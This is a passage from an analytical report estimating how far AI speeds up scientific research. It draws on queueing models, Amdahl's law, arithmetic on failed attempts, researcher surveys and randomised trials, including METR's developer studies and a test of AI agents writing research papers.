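- a congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is the share of the time that the reviewing team is busy;
- a variability factor, (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of handling times divided by the square of their average;
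- the average handling time.

They suspect that AI lowers the average time per task but makes it more variable, because most AI drafts need only a quick check while a few contain errors that take a long time to repair later. In their illustration, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, checking takes half an hour and 15% of drafts need later repairs, so the average task takes 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before work on it starts rises from 33 minutes to 42, even though the average task is nine minutes shorter.

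Waiting and handling together take about 93 minutes with or without AI, so in this example the variability cancels the time saved but does little further harm. When more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, AI also shortens the wait itself, because a team near its limit benefits greatly from any cut in its average workload. A rise in arrivals does more harm than the variability. If faster drafting raised arrivals from 0.5 to 0.8 tasks per hour, the average wait with AI would be about two hours.

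Bartolucci and Vivo also ask when AI can stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing. Checking a draft, plus the expected time for repairs, has to take less human time than doing the task by hand, and enough tasks have to go through AI. With the figures above and 1.1 tasks arriving per hour, the backlog stops growing only if more than 61% of tasks go through AI. Above about 1.18 tasks per hour, even sending every task through AI would not be enough.

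Bartolucci and Vivo work out the best policy for a reviewer who weighs the harm from a missed error against the delay each check causes for everyone waiting. As the queue grows, this reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the rest. In one calculation, an increase in the number of risky drafts raised the perceived chance of error at which checking began from 11% to 33%. Scrutiny therefore falls when bad drafts are most common. In research, a missed error may not surface until someone has built an experiment on it.

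Wang describes an equivalent problem in chip design, where an AI agent can propose more variants than the engineers and their testing tools can examine. The number of candidates then rises while the number of accepted changes falls. Wang recommends using quick filters to limit what enters the slow tests, and keeping every mandatory final check. An accurate filter keeps the queue under control and raises the share of slow tests that succeed.

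### Fewer failed attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal takes five years and 10% of attempts succeed. A team that starts again after every failure needs ten attempts on average, or 50 years. If better choices at the start raise the success rate to 20%, the team needs five attempts on average, or 25 years. The overall speedup is 2x, although each attempt still takes five years. Drug development is the usual example, since most candidates that enter human trials fail.

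In general, if one attempt takes time T and succeeds with probability p, the expected time to a success is T/p. AI can change both numbers, so

S = (T before / T after) × (p after / p before)

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can shorten each attempt, but not how much it can reduce the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt takes five years, including one year to choose and design the candidate, and success takes ten attempts on average. If the attempts run one after another, the expected time is 50 years. An AI that chose and designed candidates instantly would cut this to 40 years, a speedup of 1.25x. An AI that still took a year but doubled each candidate's chance of success would cut it to 25 years. An AI that did both would cut it to 20 years.

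Reducing the number of attempts is the main general reply to the Amdahl argument, because it works even if sceptics are right that experiments and regulatory review won't get faster. The number of times a team goes through those slow steps depends on decisions it makes beforehand, and these draw on reading, prediction and design, which AI can improve. The speedup from fewer attempts can't exceed 1/p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, since a team can't do better than succeeding every time. That limit is 10x when one attempt in ten succeeds but only 2x when half do, so the reply is strongest in fields where most attempts fail.

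The 50 years is the total time spent on attempts, and a rich company or a large field can run many attempts at once. If ten teams each start a five-year attempt together, and all start again if none succeeds, the first success takes 7.7 years on average at a 10% success rate and 5.6 years at 20%. Doubling the success rate therefore makes the first success arrive only about 1.4x faster, but it still doubles the number of successes. A field with 100 such attempts under way at any time completes 20 a year, so it would go from two successes a year to four.

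Detecting failures sooner also saves time. Suppose a reliable test in the original example exposed every bad candidate after one year instead of five. The nine expected failures would take nine years and the success five, so the team would need 14 years on average instead of 50. For chips, Wang suggests that preventing failed production runs may matter more than every local speedup. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured version, although a vendor sponsored the survey and respondents judged their own projects. Suppose 86% of projects need another run that adds 30 weeks, and four more weeks of checking would lower that share to 60%. The checking would avoid nearly eight weeks of reruns on average, about twice the time it takes.

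*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models how better prediction reduces the number of tests. A scientist ranks possible designs by their predicted chance of success and tests them in that order, stopping at the first success or when the next design's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test. Better prediction raises the predicted chance for the top few designs and lowers it for most others.

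For instance, suppose a chemist has ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of working. Testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes 6.5 tests on average and succeeds about 65% of the time. A better model then identifies three candidates with a 30% chance each and shows that the rest have almost none. Testing only those three succeeds about as often but takes 2.2 tests on average. The model reduces the number of tests without making any test faster or adding new candidates.

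In this model, better prediction can make more designs worth testing, so the scientist may search for longer and succeed more often. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains may not appear without substantial investment in testing capacity. A laboratory that tests one candidate at a time can use each result to decide whether to continue, but has to wait for each one. Testing many at once is faster but wastes tests. Faster tests help sequential testing more, so Agrawal and colleagues expect laboratories to settle on either slow tests run in parallel or fast tests run in sequence. They think public money could help science move to fast sequential testing, and mention a large Canadian grant for "self-driving labs", in which an AI chooses each experiment and a robot performs it.

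### How good the predictions have to be

The reply depends on AI that chooses better, and drug research shows how different that is from generating or screening more candidates. Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of screening them later fell tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

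To explain this, they built a statistical model in which each candidate has a score on some test, such as a laboratory assay or an animal study, and a true value as a medicine. The correlation between the two measures how well the test predicts, from 0 if the scores are useless to 1 if the test puts candidates in the right order. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.5 to 0.6, increased the share of good candidates among those chosen more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, even screening vastly more candidates made almost no difference.

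Adding tests didn't make up for poor ones. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A team screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds with a single test at a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6.

These results suggest that even a modest improvement in prediction, such as a rise of 0.1 in a correlation that few drug researchers would notice, could prevent many failed trials. But an AI that produces thousands of new molecules and ranks them no better than existing methods would do very little. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the disease models still in use tend to be the poor ones, because a model that predicts well leads to good treatments and companies then lose interest in the disease. Rising standards for new medicines would also make success rarer, because fewer candidates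 would be good enough.

Predictions also have to match the final outcome, not just the next test. An AI that learns from laboratory assays may become excellent at finding molecules that pass them, but those molecules may still fail in patients. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can even lower the share of good candidates if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with the real outcome. Wang gives the same warning about AI systems that check one another's work. They may share training data and mistaken assumptions, so their agreement on a flawed check is weak evidence that a design is sound.

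People who know the field can catch some of these errors. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that AI helped drug discovery most at companies with enough expertise to filter out false positives. The benefit was also greatest for drugs of medium novelty. If this pattern holds elsewhere, AI will save the fewest failed attempts on the most original projects, which have little past evidence to learn from.

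The data needed to predict which candidates will succeed comes from the slow step itself. To predict success after five years, a model needs records of candidates that people followed for five years, including the ones that failed. A team that always tests the candidate most likely to succeed also learns little about the rest. Agrawal and colleagues point out that scientists may do better to run some tests that will probably fail, because the results improve later predictions. Each such test uses up an attempt, so the gains from better choices may take several rounds of experiments to appear.

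## Surveys of where researchers' time goes and what AI saves

Many of the time shares used in Amdahl's formula are one person's guess. Surveys of researchers provide better estimates, and some also cover how much AI saves in practice. The reported time shares imply ceilings of roughly 1.7x to 3.7x on the overall speedup. Researchers' estimates of how much AI already helps them range from about 1.2x to more than 10x, partly because the surveys word the question differently.

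### How researchers divide their time

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) surveyed 31 PhD students in computer systems, the field that designs databases, networks and operating systems. A typical project has five stages: formulating a problem, building a framework for testing solutions (often a simulator), designing an algorithm, evaluating it and writing the paper. The students spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them, so everything else took 58.4%.

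AI can now do those two stages in a loop. A language model proposes an algorithm, a simulator scores it, and the program shows the model some earlier attempts before it tries again. In most of the case studies, the loop matched or beat the best human design within a few hours, for at most a few tens of dollars. One algorithm for balancing work across the chips that run a language model was five times as fast as the best known alternative.

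With f at 41.6%, the project can run at most 1.71x faster. A tool that cuts weeks of design and testing to hours already comes close to that limit, so a better version would add almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues say their tool makes it no easier to choose a problem, build the simulator or write the paper, so other tools would have to help with those steps. If coding and writing assistants halved the time for everything else, the project would run up to 3.4x faster than without any of these tools.

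The other stages may not stay the same size, however. The loop is only as good as its simulator, and it is hard to build a simulator of a database or an operating system that is accurate and takes little compute to run. A group that relies on the loop may therefore spend longer on building simulators than it used to. The ceiling also applies only to papers whose core contribution is an algorithm that improves performance, which make up a little over a third of papers at the leading systems conferences.

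Professors sit on more committees than PhD students do. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites an interview in which Mike Lauer, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health, said that American scientists spend roughly 45% of their time on administration. According to the same interview, grant applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to more than 100. The 45% figure is second-hand and probably rough. If it is right, an AI that did all the science instantly but none of the paperwork could speed up research by at most 2.2x, and one that did all the paperwork instantly but none of the science could speed it up by at most 1.8x.

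Administration limits the gain more if it grows with the number of projects. Suppose a professor divides research hours the way the students do, so the algorithm loop takes about 23% of the professor's week. If every project brings its own paperwork, such as grant applications, the ceiling drops from 1.71x to 1.3x. If the amount of paperwork stays the same however many projects the professor finishes, as with annual reports and committee meetings, the remaining hours can still produce up to 1.71x as much research. The surveys don't break the 45% down into these two kinds of paperwork.

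### The nine tasks of a biomedical project

Hebenstreit and colleagues, whose 36-month example gave the 10x figure in the opening section, also tried to measure the inputs to that calculation. They split a biomedical project into one physical task, running the experiments, and eight cognitive tasks: synthesising existing knowledge, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, analysing data, interpreting results, preparing the manuscript, and getting it published.

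A search of five years of literature, up to March 2025, found 20 concrete numbers for speedups in 16 publications. These examples are typical.

| Work | Without AI or robots | With them | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing cell measurements from one instrument | 10–20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–4x |
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300x |
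| Finding which genes differ in activity between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140x |
| Making a set of 20 chemical compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7x |
| Engineering a protein, shipping delays included | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2x |

The speedups fall into two clusters, one below 3x and the other above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones. The 2x in the 36-month example comes from the lower cluster, while the 100x for thinking and 25x for laboratory work in that example's extreme case come from the upper one.

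The two clusters in the table may reflect what was timed. The largest speedups come from timing a program on one self-contained task, leaving out the work a person does before and after. The protein project's time includes shipping, and its speedup is at most 2x. Its developers thought that better planning could cut the project to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two, but nobody had done either. The main exception to this pattern is a system that ran whole research cycles in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks, but that research was entirely computational. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that speeding up narrow tasks is different from shortening projects, and that journals may favour more impressive numbers.

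Their panel of eight researchers, each of whom had led a study published in a prominent journal, also reported how long that project took and how much of the time went to each task. The projects took 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks took up 73% of that time. The most time-consuming tasks were running experiments, getting the paper published and analysing data. If the laboratory work took as long as before, a project could go at most 3.7 times as fast, even if AI did all the cognitive work instantly. Doubling the speed of the cognitive work would make it about 1.6 times as fast.

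Even 3.7x overstates the speedup from faster thinking, because two of the "cognitive" tasks consist largely of waiting. Ethics committees take between 50 and 138 days on average to approve a study, and an AI that fills in the form 100 times faster won't make the committee meet any sooner. Publication also involves waiting, for reviewers. The eight researchers reported calendar months, which include these waits. Cheng and colleagues describe their students' answers as shares of effort, which may barely reflect the months a paper spends with reviewers.

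The eight researchers saw a table of the numbers from the literature before they judged the future speedups. This could have raised their answers, but most were sceptical anyway. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a 100x speedup was too high, and seven of eight thought the same about generating hypotheses. Four of seven found 100x plausible for ethics approval. All eight rated the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

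Most respondents considered the need for human strategic direction a minor or insignificant limit, whereas Liang argues that specifying what people want is the bottleneck. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the questionnaire asked respondents to imagine an AI that makes decisions autonomously, which assumes that most of Liang's problem is already solved. Their answers provide little evidence about whether such an AI is likely.

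### The 2026 study by Google and MIT

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, is the largest recent study across the sciences. It uses a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, from which automated classifiers picked out scientific work. It also uses an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather, with records of how often researchers cite them, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

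Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day. They use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. General models like Gemini help with analysis, code and manuscripts, while specialised ones generate data, classify it and make predictions within one field.

The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. If they work 40 hours a week, they now finish in that time what would have taken about 47 hours, a speedup of about 1.18x in labour time. This is well below any of the time-share ceilings. Their reinvestment of the saved time also supports the substitution models' assumption that people can move saved hours to other work.

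Researchers spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. According to Codreanu, quoted in Hall (2026), *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If checking time has not been subtracted from the seven hours, a researcher who spends a quarter of them on checks saves just over five hours, and the speedup drops to 1.13x. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, health and life scientists report the most checking, which for them often means running the experiment that the prediction was supposed to inform.

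About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. This is roughly what Amdahl's law and the queueing models predict when generating hypotheses gets much faster but testing them doesn't.

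The reported backlog is also weaker evidence than it first appears. More than half of the respondents did not report a growing backlog, and a list of untested ideas can grow just because writing one down now takes a minute. Codreanu told Gamble that the team had not examined how good the waiting hypotheses were, although he suspects that most are worth considering. If they are mediocre, little is lost by leaving them untested. Hall also points out that the researchers came from online panels, which may have a higher share of frequent AI users than science as a whole. Google also sells Gemini, though its staff had no obvious commercial reason to advertise the backlog.

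Managers in the drug industry describe a similar pattern. The Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 300 of them in spring 2026. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% in research analysis, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. These are opinions about where AI is useful and don't measure speedup, but the 1% suggests that a 25x gain in physical work is far off.

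Usage records avoid some of the faults of memory because the software logs what people do, but counting tasks doesn't measure how long they take. Axios's *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026) describes the wider study of Gemini use from which the scientific sample came, and reports that the average worker uses AI for only 21% of tasks. That figure can't be used as f in Amdahl's formula, because f is a share of time and tasks differ enormously in length. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers* reports that, among scientific users, the heaviest fifth in each field make nearly 7% of their requests for work that OpenAI estimates would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for everyone else. If each of these long requests replaces four hours of work and each of the others replaces 15 minutes, the long ones account for more than half of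 the human work that the heaviest users' requests replace.

### METR's survey of value and speed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI made their work 3x faster. By that estimate, they do work in a 40-hour week that would have taken 120 hours without AI, compared with 47 hours for the scientists in the Google study, who saved seven hours a week.

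The two surveys covered different groups. Half of METR's respondents regularly use Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on its own, while the Google survey covered scientists of all kinds. The questions also differed. METR designed its survey to separate speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more the work is worth to the respondent's team or managers). The median answers to its three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

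One person can truthfully give both answers. For example, a researcher might have spent 40 hours a week on core work before AI. Now she spends 20 hours on core work at the old pace and 20 hours directing AI on extra jobs, such as interactive charts of her data, that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Her week's output would once have taken 120 hours, so she reports a 3x speedup. But she never used to make the charts because they weren't worth 100 hours. If they are worth as much as 40 hours of core work, the value of her week has risen from 40 to 60 hours of core work, or 1.5x, even though she now does half as much core work.

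METR therefore expects speed to overstate value, and thinks value is closer to what matters for research progress, but value is much harder to estimate. Respondents were asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire, and about the fraction of the value. Answers to the months and fraction questions should have matched once METR inverted one of them, but they didn't. Respondents put their uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

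There are good reasons to discount these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may care more about AI than those who didn't. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could look at public work from two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. It thought one of the seven did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that the gain was in the quantity of work rather than its value. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that participants in METR's early-2025 randomised trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

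The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR gives it little weight because employers receive most of the benefit when an employee becomes more productive, and METR used an AI model to estimate the salaries. Polls of staff at Anthropic tend to measure speed, and METR recommends that companies ask managers about value instead.

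### One task, many estimates

People who have just done the same job can disagree about how much time AI saved. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a group of climate scientists who used an AI system to write one assessment of the evidence in their field, then estimated how much faster it had made the work. The reported percentages fit a group of 13 in which seven said 2x to 3x, one said 4x to 6x, one said 7x to 10x, and four said more than 10x. Their estimates of how long a comparable assessment would have taken without AI varied far less, from 100 to more than 200 hours.

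None of the scientists had done the assessment both ways, so each compared a real experience with an imagined one. They had also added most of the final report's content themselves, so a scientist who counted only the time until the AI's first draft would report a larger speedup than one who also counted the rewriting. Nearly a third agreed that the draft had anchored their thinking, which even an exact estimate of time saved wouldn't measure.

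Surveys are better at showing a trend, such as a bottleneck moving towards the laboratory, than at supplying a number for Amdahl's law. Asking the same people the same question repeatedly, as METR hopes to do, would help a little. If someone always exaggerates by half, their answers will still show whether the gain is rising, but not how large it is.

### A small share of the hours can matter a great deal

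Time shares also don't measure how much depends on a step. Choosing a problem may take a student a few weeks, but the value of the following year's work depends on it. About half of the scientists in the Google survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it was making research agendas in their field broader and more ambitious. If AI does lead scientists to choose safer projects, they might finish projects sooner but learn less from each one, and a survey of hours saved would measure only the gain in speed.

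Time shares can also understate what AI saves. The eight biomedical researchers ranked reading and synthesising the literature among their least time-consuming tasks. Suppose it takes 5% of a 72-month project, the share Blekhman used for reading and hypotheses together. Instant reading would then save less than four months. But if more thorough reading showed that one in eight planned projects would repeat something that had already failed elsewhere, the researchers would avoid an average of nine months of wasted work per planned project.

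## Controlled experiments with AI assistance

In a randomised trial, researchers assign AI to people or tasks by chance and compare measured results, whereas surveys rely on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. Trials in programming and laboratory biology have found much smaller effects than participants and experts predicted, and in one trial AI slowed people down. But these trials covered hours or weeks of work, and many research projects last years.

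### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

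Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. If so, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 jobs that took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Listing the jobs in advance mattered because people with AI can write longer code, or split one job into three, without getting more done.

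Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, a speedup of 0.84x. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, who predicted average cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers' predictions of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they largely knew which jobs were long, but they misjudged how AI changed those times. This suggests that researchers' reports of how they divide their time may be more reliable than their reports of how much time AI saves.

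Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. Many said that it lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, but they warn that these findings rest on small subsets of the data.

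The 19% slowdown is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and in the raw averages AI jobs took 34% longer. The 19% estimate is lower because it adjusts for the AI group's jobs being slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions. The programmers were also unusual in knowing a huge body of code intimately. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers built a simple web server from scratch and finished 56% faster with AI. Much research code is probably closer to the web server, because scientists often write a short new program to analyse one dataset.

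### METR's second trial

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025, when many programmers were already using agents, which are AI tools that carry out a whole job with little supervision. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The table shows METR's estimates of the change in task time, converted into speedups.

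| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the newer intervals include 1x, which would mean no speedup. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and that the table understates the speedup because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks by hand, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

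Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts two of them to 12 minutes but doesn't help with the rest. All ten take 16.4 hours with AI instead of 20, a speedup of 1.22x. If the programmer leaves those two out of the trial, it measures no speedup at all. METR believes only a minority of programmers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, but these may be the ones AI helps most.

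Some of this also happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance.

Timing the tasks had also become harder. A programmer who sets an agent to work and turns to something else for 40 minutes has no obvious way to divide that time between the two jobs. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it is. Some participants also said the quality of their work differed with AI, so the times may not be for results of equal quality.

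*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer whom AI helped most. The 25% figure may be partly luck, since it is the highest of 57 individual estimates. The reanalysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

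METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the new data as suggesting "material acceleration", but the fuller account calls the data only very weak evidence about how much AI's effect has grown, which is the safer reading. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same set of tasks. It could also assign AI access by person instead of by task. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who refuse to work without AI would be even less likely to sign up.

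### Novices in a biology laboratory

Much of science, unlike programming, involves physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They wanted to know whether it might help dangerous people acquire laboratory skills, but the trial is also relevant to research speed. They gave 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group's models included Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, as well as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 once they came out in August.

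Participants had to work out the procedures themselves. The main measure was how many completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which is very weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

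They then combined the results of all five tasks, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantities of genetic material. This analysis, which they had not planned in advance, suggests that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The figure compares the chances of finishing within the trial, so it isn't a speedup in the sense of Amdahl's law.

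The evidence of faster work is strongest for growing cells. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts. In the DNA assembly task, participants with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner, but the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and the two groups got their requests right at similar rates.

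AI helped people get started. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle cells better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think AI helped less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

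Trained biologists might gain more, because they can spot bad advice, or less, because they already know the procedures. Hong and colleagues also note that newer AI systems built for biology make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore specific to novices using mid-2025 models.

### Finished pieces of writing

A trial of one task can miss extra work that AI creates later. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, run in 2024 for two British government departments, compared two researchers who separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity. One used AI tools, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2, and the other didn't. The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall, a speedup of 1.3x, and the gain was especially large in analysing and combining studies.

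The officials who read the drafts thought the AI-assisted one was weaker. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025) reports that it needed 27.5 hours of revision, compared with 18.25 for the other. Only four of the 38 sources cited across the two reviews appeared in both, although two of the three conclusions in each were similar. With one researcher per method, an ordinary difference in working pace could account for the whole 23% time difference.

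*How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* covers 56 studies of the time or work that AI saves on literature reviews, each about one aspect of a review. Such studies give values of s, the speedup of a step, but leave out any extra revision at the end.

AI can also reduce accuracy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises a field experiment with consultants. On tasks within the AI's abilities, those who used it completed 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced results about 30% higher in quality. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

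Suppose AI cuts the time for each attempt by a quarter but lowers the success rate from 80% to 61%. Each attempt is 1.33x faster, but by the formula for repeated attempts, someone who has to start again after every wrong answer gets a right one only about 1.02x faster. If nobody notices the wrong answers, the work looks 1.33x faster, but 39% of the answers are wrong.

The largest of these experiments on scientific writing tested feedback instead of drafting. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomised about 31,000 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. In June and August 2024 they emailed AI-written comments on half the papers to their authors. Within a month, those authors had posted 12.55% more revised versions than authors who received no comments. Few people revise a preprint in any given month, so this amounts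 to about one extra revision per 200 papers. The effect was clearest for authors outside English-speaking countries and for early-career authors.

Wang and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because it includes authors who never opened the email. But the control group received no email, so the email may have prompted some revisions simply by reminding authors of their paper. Authors who were emailed also made somewhat more substantive changes, though the evidence is only suggestive. The experiment supports the idea that AI comments can prompt some scientists to revise their work, but it doesn't measure whether their papers improved or their projects finished sooner.

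### Agents given a whole research question

The trials above tested people who used AI as an assistant, whereas Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents an entire project. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked an agent to write a paper answering it. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables of numbers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Some of the original authors graded the results.

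These are two case studies with no control group. Kirgis and colleagues didn't give human researchers the same questions, budget and deadline, so nobody knows how many would have passed.

Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on AI models and separate computing credits. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

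The original authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The trouble started when experiments failed. The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. The agent working on changed data tried several ways of detecting the change, none of which worked, and concluded that no such method could exist. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

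Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers criticise the drafts, and their comments included many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about changed data made the opposite mistake. It used up its budget in just over two days, leaving little for larger experiments or for writing, and its paper had many of the same faults.

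These results suggest that the bottleneck was research judgment, meaning the ability to choose worthwhile questions and experiments and interpret the results. The agents left half their budget unspent, so more computing wouldn't have helped. A person who supplied the judgment might still have saved weeks of engineering by using the agents, but Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working alone, so their study can't be used to estimate researcher uplift. A speedup can't be calculated either, because the agents never reached the result.

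The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To reduce the effect of such biases, the researchers asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would write a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

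### From two-hour tasks to two-year projects

Even a perfect trial of one task leaves most of a long project unmeasured. In the 100-week project, coding and analysis take 20 weeks. If AI cut that time by 18%, as it did for METR's returning programmers, and all the time saved came off the schedule, the project would take 96.4 weeks, a speedup of 1.04x.

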